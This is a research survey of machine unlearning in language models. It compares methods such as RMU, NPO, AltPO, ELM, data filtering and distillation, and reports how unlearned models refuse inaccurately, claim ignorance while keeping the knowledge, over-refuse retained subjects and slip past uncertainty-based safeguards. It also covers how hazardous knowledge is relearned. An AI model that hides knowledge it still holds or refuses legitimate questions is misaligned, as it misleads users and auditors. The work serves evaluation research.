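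Filtered and unlearned models can both score low on WMDP, but they respond very differently to further training. Feng, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive*, describe an earlier experiment in which a model scored 29.9 per cent on the biology questions after RMU. Training it on five examples from the retain set raised the score to 62.4 per cent, close to the 64.4 per cent before unlearning. The filtered models of O'Brien and colleagues resisted up to 10,000 steps of training on 300 million tokens of text about biological threats. The two experiments used different models and training data, but that is unlikely to explain such a large difference.

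Fast relearning does not prove that the knowledge was there all along. Feng and colleagues took a model released before TOFU and trained it on multiple-choice questions about some of the benchmark's fictitious authors, and it improved on questions about the others. The model could not have known anything about them, so it must have picked up patterns in the questions. An evaluator should therefore give an ignorant model the same training for comparison. Kaleem did this, and the models unlearned with NPO and RMU recovered the missing birthplaces faster than a model that had never learned them.

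### "I don't know" as a fifth option

In their study of repeated sampling, Reisizadeh and colleagues added the option "Sorry, I don't know the answer" to WMDP's biology questions. The original model chose it 12 per cent of the time, the RMU model 63 per cent and the NPO model 94 per cent. The two unlearned models look as if they recognise the limits of their knowledge.

Gu, Du and colleagues (2026) tested that interpretation in *Unlearners Can Lie* by replacing the text of the fifth option, "I don't know", with an irrelevant sentence, such as "I like the weather in California". A version of Llama-3-8B unlearned with NPO chose "I don't know" 71.0 per cent of the time, and the irrelevant sentence 71.1 per cent of the time when that replaced it. In another experiment, shuffling the options reduced an NPO model's choice of "I don't know" to 19 per cent, about what random choice would give. The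 models were avoiding the first four positions, whatever the fifth one contained.

Position may not explain the results of Reisizadeh and colleagues, who compared the probabilities of the options' full texts instead of their letters. But NPO lowers the probability of text about hazardous biology, so almost any harmless sentence might have been the most probable option. They would have needed to include an irrelevant option to rule this out. The scoring method can also change the result a lot. In the main test by Gu and colleagues, an RMU model chose "I don't know" only 9 per cent of the time.

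### Fluent false answers

A user who sees a fluent, specific answer will usually take it for knowledge. If unlearning flattens the probabilities for every token, the answer is unlikely to be fluent. But if it flattens them only for the first tokens of a birthplace, "Lisbon", "Porto" and "Madrid" might become equally likely. If the model picks "Porto", it can complete the sentence with normal confidence, as in "Porto, Portugal, where she attended school", and the user cannot see that the city was picked at random.

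PALU, the method of Zhai and colleagues, flattens the output in this selective way. In their tests on TOFU with Llama-2-7B, it scored 0.81 for fluency, compared with 0.89 for the retrained model and 0.48 for PDU, which flattens every token of the answer. PALU's greater fluency makes it more pleasant to use than PDU, but presumably also makes its wrong answers easier to believe.

Methods that suppress only the true answer can lead a model to give a false one without flattening its predictions. Yuan and colleagues asked a model unlearned with NPO to name an author born in Kuwait City on a particular date. It answered "Fatima Al-Sabah" instead of Basil Mahfouz Al-Kuwaiti. False answers can also concern people whose data nobody asked to remove. Another NPO model stated that Yevgeny Grimkov, an author in the retain set, had published five novels instead of nine.

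Confidence is a poor warning sign in such cases. Gu and colleagues found that the entropy of the first token in multiple-choice answers fell sharply after gradient ascent and NPO. The models had become more certain while losing much of their general ability.

Maximum-entropy unlearning does not make models admit ignorance either. When Gu and colleagues used it to remove biological knowledge from Zephyr-7B, the model refused only 3.6 per cent of open-ended questions on the subject, compared with 1.9 per cent before unlearning and 1.4 per cent after RMU instead. They counted a reply as a refusal if it contained a phrase such as "I don't know", so the remaining replies could have been guesses, gibberish or correct answers.

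### Gibberish, false answers and refusals

False answers do the most harm when someone acts on them. Gu and colleagues give the example of Vioxx, a painkiller withdrawn because of serious heart risks. When asked about it, an RMU model invented a description, while an NPO model repeated meaningless tokens. The tokens were useless, but a patient could not mistake them for medical advice.

Plausible false statements about real people can damage their reputations. Yuan and colleagues prefer gibberish to such statements, partly for fear of legal disputes. But real ignorance produces them too, as the invented answers of TOFU's retrained model show. A developer who matched that model perfectly would reproduce its false claims.

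The reply is right that an invented biography is not evidence of unlearning. But someone who has asked a company to remove their data has reason to object if the model then produces new false claims about them, even if retraining without the data would have led to the same claims. Preventing false claims is a separate goal from imitating ignorance, and a developer may have to choose between the two.

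Refusals avoid both nonsense and false claims. *Unlearning vs. Obfuscation* (2025) treats them as a sign of successful unlearning because it assumes that a modern assistant refuses when it has no answer, but many assistants guess instead, as earlier sections showed. A refusal may also conceal intact knowledge. When Gu and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B to refuse questions about biological threats, its accuracy on the multiple-choice version fell only from 71.1 to 70.7 per cent.

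Such refusals are often unstable. When Gu and colleagues added refusal training to the RMU model, it refused 63 per cent of questions. They then asked the model whether it was really sure it did not know, and the share of questions it still refused fell to 26 per cent.

Refusals can also spread to the wrong subjects. In Yuan and colleagues' test on real people, three methods that taught the model to refuse gave it a utility score of zero for people it was supposed to remember. The score is a harmonic mean, so a single measure near zero is enough to cause this, but Yuan and colleagues attribute it to excessive ignorance about those people. A user who asked about one of them would probably assume the model had never heard of the person. Adding a loss that protects the original answers raised the score to 0.53.

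### Safeguards based on uncertainty

Many automatic safeguards assume that high entropy means ordinary doubt. One of the best known uses semantic entropy, which Farquhar and colleagues introduced in *Detecting Hallucinations in Large Language Models Using Semantic Entropy* (2024). The system samples several answers to a question and groups them by meaning, as Nakkiran and colleagues did to measure calibration. If P(c) is the share of answers in group c, then

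semantic entropy = −Σ P(c) log P(c)

If all the answers are versions of "Paris", the result is zero. If ten answers all have different meanings, the result is log 10, or about 2.3 nats. A high value suggests that the model is making up its answers.

The averages Xu and colleagues measured at knowledge tokens give a rough estimate of what this method would return after unlearning. With ten samples and one-word answers that all differ in meaning, memorised facts would score about 0.9 nats, invented facts about 1.9, and uniform output 2.3. A system with a threshold of 1.5 would flag both the invented facts and the uniform output, and its operator could not tell which answers were uncertain because of unlearning.

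Semantic entropy is harder to predict for longer answers, because the grouping step has to compare strings of gibberish. If it puts each string in its own group, the entropy is again 2.3 nats. If it puts them all in one group, the entropy is zero, and the safeguard passes the gibberish as a confident answer. These are predictions based on how the method works, not measurements.

Semantic entropy is also unsuitable for a model that repeats one false answer. Farquhar and colleagues designed it for arbitrary errors, which change from sample to sample. If gradient ascent has moved most of the probability to a single wrong name, most samples give that name and the score is low.

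A related safeguard blocks answers when entropy is high. When Goel and colleagues applied this rule to an RMU model, forget quality rose slightly, but utility fell from 0.51 to 0.48. The model's entropy was still low on some questions about the forgotten material, so the rule did not block them. It presumably also blocked some harmless questions because they were difficult.

Induced uncertainty could help bring the removed material back. Some systems search the web when a model seems unsure. After maximum-entropy unlearning, such a system would be especially likely to search for the removed facts, and the model could then repeat them from the search results. O'Brien and colleagues found that even their filtered models could use hazardous information when someone supplied it in the prompt.

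Image classifiers could have a similar problem. Suppose a company removes one person's face from a recognition system by flattening the output for it. An OOD detector would treat new photographs of that person as unfamiliar and might send them to staff for labelling. If the company then trained on the labelled photographs, the system would relearn the face. Nobody seems to have tested either scenario, but a developer could prevent both by keeping a record of what should stay forgotten.

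### Gaps in related harmless subjects

Unlearning can also create unintended ignorance. Ko, Just and colleagues (2025), in *Probing Knowledge Holes in Unlearned LLMs*, used keywords from WMDP's biology texts to write harmless questions. They excluded questions that could be answered from the texts, which left 105. A language model graded the answers from 1 to 10. No answer received the lowest grade before unlearning, but 45.7 per cent did after unlearning with RMU, and these were typically incomplete or unintelligible.

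Standard benchmarks barely showed the damage. Accuracy on MMLU, a collection of exam questions, fell only from 58.5 to 57.4 per cent. An evaluator who relied on MMLU would conclude that the model had lost hazardous knowledge and almost nothing else.

Ko and colleagues also trained another model to search for questions that the unlearned model could not answer. In the resulting set, 98.7 per cent of answers received the lowest grade. Because the search selected questions that caused failures, this figure does not measure how common failures are, but the results do show that the gaps extend beyond the questions based on keywords. For example, the unlearned model failed on a question about how virology relates to molecular biology and medicine.

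The gaps were hard to repair. After a different unlearning method, based on gradient ascent, 38.5 per cent of answers to the keyword questions received the lowest grade. Further training on the questions the model had failed reduced this to zero. But harmful replies, which unlearning had eliminated, rose to 10 per cent with one training loss and 90 per cent with another, and a new search still found questions the model could not answer.

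*Exploring and Bridging Knowledge Holes in Unlearned Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) extends the idea to models that handle images, where a gap may come from the picture, the wording of the question or their combination.

Gaps like these can also occur without unlearning. O'Brien and colleagues' strongest filter removed 8.4 per cent of the pretraining documents by keyword, so their models may also have missed some harmless virology, although the researchers observed no loss in unrelated abilities. How a model fails is more revealing. A model that has read little virology should still write a readable answer, even if it is wrong, but many of the failures that Ko and colleagues found were incoherent.

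Ko and colleagues did not test a maximum-entropy method. In Gu and colleagues' study, maximum-entropy unlearning lowered MMLU accuracy from 58.5 to 54.0 per cent, while RMU lowered it only to 57.5 per cent. Maximum-entropy unlearning could therefore leave gaps in neighbouring subjects at least as large as those left by RMU, but this too is a prediction.

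## Removal methods that imitate ignorance more closely

Maximum-entropy unlearning uses the same uniform target for every item, but a model's real ignorance varies from item to item. He, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Natural Machine Unlearning*, retrained classifiers that sort photographs into 20 broad groups, leaving out one kind of picture each time. The classifier trained without rocket pictures put only 3 per cent of them in the right group. The one trained without sea pictures still put 80 per cent of them in the right group, presumably because they resemble other landscapes. Several removal methods try to reproduce more of this variation than maximum-entropy unlearning does, or to make the model actually ignorant.

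### Stopping at the level of unseen data

Kurmanji, Triantafillou and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Unbounded Machine Unlearning*, start from a method that overshoots and then go back to an earlier point in its training. Their method, SCRUB, trains a copy of the original classifier. The loss keeps the copy's outputs close to the original's on the retain set and pushes them away on the forget set, where it contains the term

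−KL(P_original ‖ P_copy)

Like gradient ascent, this term has no stopping point, so the error on the removed images can rise high enough to identify them.

To correct this, the developer saves a checkpoint, a copy of the weights, after every pass through the data, and sets aside images that the model has never trained on from the same classes as the forget set. At the end of training, the developer measures the model's error on these unseen images and "rewinds" to the checkpoint whose error on the forget set is closest to it. Suppose the final model misclassifies 60 per cent of the dogs in the forget set but only 20 per cent of the unseen dogs. If an earlier checkpoint misclassified 21 per cent of the dogs in the forget set, the developer would release that checkpoint.

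Kurmanji and colleagues tested rewinding by removing 100 images of one CIFAR-10 class. A simple membership inference attack on the final checkpoint told removed images from unseen ones with 78.0 per cent accuracy, where guessing would give 50. Rewinding to an earlier checkpoint reduced the accuracy to 58.7 per cent, compared with 54.0 for a model retrained without the removed images. In the other three tests, the final checkpoint already had about the right error. Rewinding matters most when the forget set is a small part of a class, because the model can still recognise most unseen images of that class.

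The procedure requires little beyond storage and some unseen data, but it matches only the average error. *Towards Lifecycle Unlearning Commitment Management* (2025) measured how confident 128 classifiers were about images they had not trained on. Of 30,000 images, 21 per cent typically got low confidence, 52 per cent moderate and 27 per cent high. A checkpoint with the right average error could therefore be too uncertain about the easy images and too confident about the hard ones. A test that models each image separately, such as U-LiRA, could detect this.

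### Entropy on invented facts as a stopping rule

A developer could adapt rewinding to language models by using the entropy on invented facts as the reference, which averaged 3.96 nats in the measurements by Xu and colleagues. The developer would save checkpoints during maximum-entropy unlearning and release the one whose entropy on the removed facts was closest to the level for invented facts of the same type. Measuring that level before unlearning starts would be safer, because the flattening may spread to unfamiliar names.

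However, entropy alone would be an unreliable stopping rule. Suppose a model gives the right answer a probability of 71 per cent and spreads the other 29 per cent evenly over a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens. Its entropy is also about 3.96 nats, but it will usually answer correctly. The developer would also have to check that the right answer was no more likely than similar wrong ones, and that the probabilities of the top few tokens were typical of the model's responses to questions about invented facts.

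Even then, every checkpoint might fail. Yuan and colleagues' method flattens the model's predictions at every token of a passage, so predictions of grammatical words could become abnormally uncertain before uncertainty about the facts reached the right level. A loss applied only to the tokens that carry the facts would suit the rule better, but nobody seems to have tested one on a language model.

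### Blended images

He and colleagues attribute overshooting to the training examples. If a developer labels a picture of a bird as a lorry, the classifier learns a false connection that contradicts the rest of its data, and more training strengthens it. Their method, NatMU, mixes each removed image with retained ones so that the new label is partly true.

For each removed image, NatMU finds the four wrong classes that the original model considers most likely and takes one retained image from each. It blends the two pictures pixel by pixel:

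blend = m · removed image + (1 − m) · retained image

The weight m varies gradually across the image, so each of the four blends shows a different part of the removed image clearly. Each blend gets the retained image's label, and the classifier trains on all the blends together with the retain set. To predict the label, it has to rely on the retained image and ignore the removed one.

The following results are for removing a random 1 per cent of CIFAR-100 images. He et al. tuned every method so that its accuracy on the removed images was close to the retrained model's. The last column gives the share of removed images that an entropy-based membership test classed as training data.

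| Model | Accuracy on removed images | Classed as training data |
|---|---|---|
| Retrained | 75.3% | 55.2% |
| NatMU | 75.1% | 41.7% |
| Random relabelling | 75.7% | 7.3% |
| Incompetent teacher | 74.2% | 2.4% |

The retrained model had not trained on any of these images, but it was confident enough about many of them that the test misclassified them. After random relabelling or training with an incompetent teacher, the model still gave the right answer three times out of four, but with an entropy that hardly any training image would have. Entropy would therefore reveal the removal even though accuracy would not. NatMU closed most of this gap, leaving 13.5 percentage points. It also needs the retain set, which a developer may no longer have.

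Removing a class can also leave a model confidently wrong. *Delete and Retain* (2025) describes a document classifier that, after a class was deleted, gave high confidence to the label it had previously ranked second. Its entropy on documents from the deleted class would be low, so an examiner looking for flat outputs would find nothing unusual.

### Plausible alternative answers

For language models, Mekala, Dorna and colleagues (2024), in *Alternate Preference Optimization for Unlearning Factual Knowledge in Large Language Models*, replace the removed answer with invented ones. Their method, AltPO, first asks the model to write plausible answers to each question with the facts changed. Training then makes these alternatives more likely and the original answer less likely. Let r_a be the probability of an alternative now, divided by its probability before unlearning, and let r_f be the same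 ratio for the original answer. The loss on the forget set simplifies to

L = (2/β) log(1 + (r_f / r_a)^β)

where β is a constant. NPO has the same loss without r_a, so it pushes the original answer down without giving the model anything to put in its place.

The added term makes the model's answers much more normal. Mekala and colleagues removed a tenth of the authors in TOFU and used GPT-4o mini to judge whether the replies about them were sensible and consistent with the question. After AltPO, 86 per cent of the replies passed, compared with 20 per cent after NPO. The researchers also scored each reply with a gibberish classifier and compared the scores with the retrained model's, using the same statistical test as TOFU. The p-value was 0.92 for AltPO and about 10⁻¹³ for NPO, even though NPO passed TOFU's own test.

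The number of alternatives determines the model's confidence, meaning the probability it assigns to its own answers about the removed authors.

| Model | Forget quality | Confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 2 × 10⁻²⁰ | 0.99 |
| Retrained | 1.00 | 0.89 |
| AltPO, 1 alternative | 0.06 | 0.87 |
| AltPO, 2 alternatives | 0.10 | 0.83 |
| AltPO, 5 alternatives | 0.74 | 0.78 |
| AltPO, 10 alternatives | 0.25 | 0.65 |
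| NPO | 0.68 | 0.58 |

No version matches the retrained model on both confidence and forget quality. Training with one alternative answer brings confidence closest to the retrained model's but barely passes TOFU's test. Training with five gives the best forget quality but makes the model less confident than the retrained one. Mekala and colleagues count low confidence as an advantage, since a model should not be sure of an invented answer, but to an examiner, confidence below the retrained model's is a sign of unlearning. The researchers did not compare confidence with accuracy, so the figures do not show whether the model is calibrated.

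The alternatives may leave other traces. If a model split its probability evenly between five trained birthplaces, its entropy at the knowledge token would be 1.61 nats, far below the 3.96 for invented facts, and it would keep giving the same five birthplaces when asked repeatedly. The true answer might also appear too rarely, because AltPO's alternatives always differ from it, whereas a really ignorant model sometimes guesses right. An earlier model could avoid this if it wrote the alternatives without being told the true answer. Mekala and colleagues got about equally good results with alternatives from a base model that had never seen TOFU.

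### Imitating a novice

A developer may want to remove a whole subject, which would take too many alternative answers to write out. Gandikota, Feucht and colleagues (2024), in *Erasing Conceptual Knowledge from Language Models*, instead derive a target from the model's own idea of how a beginner writes. Their method, ELM (erasure of language memory), runs the original model on a text about the subject three times: with no introduction, with one that attributes the text to an expert, and with one that attributes it to a novice. The target for each next token x is

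P_target(x) ∝ P(x) · (P(x | novice) / P(x | expert))^η

where η sets the strength of the change. Suppose that the original model gives a technical term a probability of 0.6 and each of two everyday words 0.2. With the expert introduction the probabilities are 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1, and with the novice introduction they are 0.2, 0.4 and 0.4. If η is 1, the target gives the technical term about 0.09 and each everyday word about 0.46. Words on which the expert and the novice agree keep their relative probabilities, so most of the grammar should survive.

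Gandikota and colleagues trained small additions to the early layers of several models to match this target. Zephyr-7B's accuracy on WMDP's biology questions fell from 64.4 to 29.7 per cent, and its MMLU score from 58.5 to 56.6. Accuracy on related harmless subjects fell too. The researchers measured fluency by perplexity, which is higher when another language model assigns the replies a lower probability. Perplexity was 6.0 before unlearning, 10.9 after ELM and 24.8 after RMU.

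A model that imitates a novice still differs from one that is ignorant. When asked about vaccines and the genomes of two virus families, one ELM model gave a rambling answer that alphaviruses might be "alpha dominant" and that the matter sounded too dangerous to pursue. A model that had never been trained on virology would have little reason to call a question about vaccines dangerous.

ELM also leaves a trace inside the network. Texts on the removed subject produced abnormally large or small activations in the early layers, which returned to normal in the middle layers after ELM but stayed abnormal throughout after RMU. Someone with the weights could therefore look for signs of ELM in the early layers even if the replies seemed ordinary. Gandikota and colleagues tested accuracy, fluency and internal probes, but did not compare the unlearned model's entropy or calibration with those of a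 model that had never read about the subject.

### Training a model to state falsehoods

The obvious objection to these methods is that the developer teaches the model to say false things. This is especially clear with AltPO, whose training data contains false statements about the people or events to be forgotten. A retrained model may make up similar claims, but nobody chose them. If a company responded to a deletion request by writing five false biographies of the person and training a model to prefer these to the truth, that person would have a stronger complaint than someone about whom a model had merely guessed wrongly.

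Mekala and colleagues train on several alternatives partly because a model that confidently repeated one would spread misinformation. They suggest that the software around the model could then block answers given with low confidence. This would help only if the threshold were well chosen, since the average confidence was 0.78 even with five alternatives. Blocking would also turn the false answers into refusals, and a developer could have trained the model to refuse in the first place.

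False material may not make removal more durable either. O'Brien and colleagues had another language model rewrite their biology texts in two versions, one with subtle errors and one with radical errors, and mixed these into the last phase of training. They found no convincing improvement over leaving the original texts out. Fine-tuning on the false texts often raised the models' scores on questions about biological threats. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that even false biology helped the models use shortcuts in the questions.

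### Saying "I don't know"

Refusal training avoids false claims by teaching the model a different answer. In the simplest version that Yuan and colleagues tested, each question in the forget set gets a reply drawn at random from 100 phrases such as "I don't know". This helps users, who learn that they need another source and do not mistake a guess for a fact.

Whether the reply is honest depends on what remains in the model. Yuan and colleagues found that this training mainly made refusals more likely and had little effect on the probability of the original answers. "I don't know" may therefore be an inaccurate description of the model's state, although it is still safer than an invented biography.

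The refusals spread because the questions to be forgotten resemble the ones to be kept. The usual retain loss rewards the right answer to a retained question, but does not directly penalise a refusal. Yuan and colleagues therefore added a loss that compares the two:

L = (1/β) log(1 + (p_refusal / p_answer)^β)

Its effect grows as refusals become more likely. With β set to 1, the gradient has a weight of 0.01 when the answer is 99 times as likely as the refusal, and 0.5 when they are equally likely. In the test on real people, it restored most of the utility for people the model was supposed to remember. However, accuracy on TriviaQA, which tests general knowledge, still fell from 51 per cent before unlearning to 34 per cent, compared with 25 per cent under the ordinary retain loss. Many of the lost answers were probably refusals, since the short questions in TriviaQA look like those in the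 forget set.

Reducing over-refusal can expose who was removed. If a model refuses questions about everyone, no one can infer from a refusal that a particular person was removed. But if it answers questions about retained people, guesses about people it has no information about, and refuses only for people in the forget set, anyone with access to the chat service could compile a list of the removed people by asking about many names and noting the refusals.

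The developer could avoid this by teaching the model to refuse questions about invented people as well. Kang and colleagues found that models fine-tuned on "I don't know" answers can learn to give that reply to unfamiliar questions in general. The model would then treat removed and invented people alike, at least in the text of its replies. The developer would still have to match how often the model refuses and which phrases it uses for the two groups.

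### Filtering the training data

The surest way to imitate ignorance is never to train the model on the material. O'Brien and colleagues trained their models on 550 billion tokens after removing documents about biological threats. They used a language model to extract keywords from 24,453 scientific documents on the subject. They then ran a small classifier on each training document that contained at least two of these keywords to determine whether to remove it. The filtering took less than 1 per cent of the computation used for training.

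The filtered models scored at about chance when they had to judge each answer without seeing the other options. Fine-tuning on harmless Wikipedia text did not change their scores on the threat questions, but it quickly restored the knowledge in models that had undergone circuit breaking, a method that scrambles internal activity as RMU does.

In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) filtered individual tokens instead of whole documents. They trained models with 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters to lack medical knowledge but keep knowledge of biology. A classifier marked the medical tokens in each document. In one version, the model could read these tokens but was not trained to predict them, and in another, a placeholder replaced them. For the largest model, training on unfiltered text took only one seven-thousandth of the computation to reach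 the same loss on medical articles as the placeholder version. When whole documents were removed instead, it took about one-thirtieth. The token-filtered models scored near chance on two medical exams and did not do noticeably worse on other subjects.

Their free-text results complicate the idea that gibberish is a sign of unlearning. When the 1.8-billion-parameter models answered common health questions, token filtering made the replies about four times less coherent and relevant, and ten times less correct. These models were really ignorant, but they lacked an entire vocabulary rather than a few facts about an author. An examiner should therefore compare a model that writes badly about medicine with one that has never read about medicine, not with one that lacks a single biography.

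Neither study measured output entropy or calibration on the missing subject. Rathi and Radford report loss, which differs from entropy because a confidently wrong model has high loss and low entropy. Testing the filtered models would be a good way to learn what real ignorance of a whole subject looks like, and O'Brien and colleagues have released theirs.

Filtering the training data leaves no trace of an edit because the model was never edited, but it can leave a noticeable gap in what the model knows. An observer would suspect filtering if a model knew a lot about biology but nothing about one group of viruses. Filtering also can't help someone who asks for deletion after training, unless the developer retrains the model.

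### Copying an unlearned model into a fresh one

In *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) tested what perfect imitation of an ignorant model's outputs would achieve. They trained one small language model on English and Korean and another on English alone. Then they trained the bilingual model to match the English-only model's output distributions on both languages. They continued until the KL divergence between the two was close to zero, so the bilingual model appeared ignorant of Korean from its outputs.

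They next trained both models on Korean text for up to 500 steps. The bilingual model learned much faster than the one that had never seen Korean. When they trained a network with random weights to imitate the English-only model, it learned Korean about as slowly as that model did. The difference must therefore come from the weights the bilingual model started with. An examiner could have detected the removal easily by training the model, but would have found almost no sign of it from the output probabilities alone.

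This suggests a way to remove what unlearning leaves in the weights. Lee and colleagues applied each of three ordinary unlearning methods to the bilingual model, then trained a fresh network to copy the unlearned model's outputs, a process called distillation. One of the three methods was maximum entropy, with a uniform target on the Korean text. After distillation, the models relearned Korean much more slowly, in some cases almost as slowly as models trained on filtered data.

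Distillation can remove hidden knowledge while preserving the uniform outputs that reveal unlearning. If the teacher gives uniform outputs on Korean, the student learns to do the same, whereas a model that had never seen Korean would make skewed guesses. An examiner could correctly infer from the student's outputs that someone had intervened, but would be wrong to conclude that the student still had the knowledge. Lee and colleagues measured loss, accuracy and relearning speed, so they did not show how closely the students' entropy or calibration matched that of a model that had never learned the material.

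Training a fresh network is expensive. A cheaper version, UNDO, damages the unlearned model's weights and then repairs them by distillation:

damaged weights = (1 − α) · unlearned weights + αβ · random noise

The model keeps most of what it had, including the hidden knowledge, when α is near zero, and none of its old weights when α is 1. At its strongest setting, UNDO made the model as resistant to relearning as retraining on perfectly filtered data did, while using 60 to 80 per cent of the computation and labels for only 0.01 per cent of the training data. It also slowed relearning of the hazardous subjects in WMDP when tested on the larger Gemma-2-2B, but lowered MMLU scores by an average of 4.9 per cent. Lee and colleagues attribute the drop to a short repair phase, which used text equal to only 0.015 per cent of the original training data.

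### Whether removal should be visible

Kurmanji and colleagues argue that the right amount of forgetting depends on its purpose. To correct a harmful bias, a developer wants the highest possible error on the forget set, because the model should never repeat those labels. To protect a person's privacy, the error should rise only as far as it would after retraining.

The case for concealing a removal is strongest when the removed data concerns one person, such as a patient whose record a hospital deletes from its model. If outsiders can detect the deletion, the patient may end up more exposed than patients who never requested one, and cannot take the information back once someone has found it. On this view, an unlearning method succeeds only if outsiders cannot distinguish people whose data was removed from people whose data the model never saw.

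An auditor has good reasons to want removal to be detectable. Otherwise, someone who asks for deletion cannot check that it happened. Gandikota and colleagues also warn that developers could use such methods to remove legitimate knowledge without users knowing. Suppose a government persuades a company to remove knowledge of a massacre from its model. If the model answers just as it would about an obscure event, users will conclude that the massacre was minor or never took place. If they could see that something had been removed, they would at least know to look elsewhere.

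However, a visible signature is poor evidence that a removal worked, because a flat output or a refusal can hide intact knowledge. A better way to check a deletion would be to give an auditor confidential access to the weights and a list of what the developer removed. The auditor could train a copy of the model on the removed items and see whether it learned them faster than comparable new items. Outsiders would see neither the list nor a signature. For whole subjects, such as biological weapons, the developer could publish the list, since it would expose no individual.

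This arrangement would serve both the patient and the auditor as long as the list was complete. It would not expose a company that left the massacre off its list, and the better a method imitates ignorance, the harder that omission would be to find.
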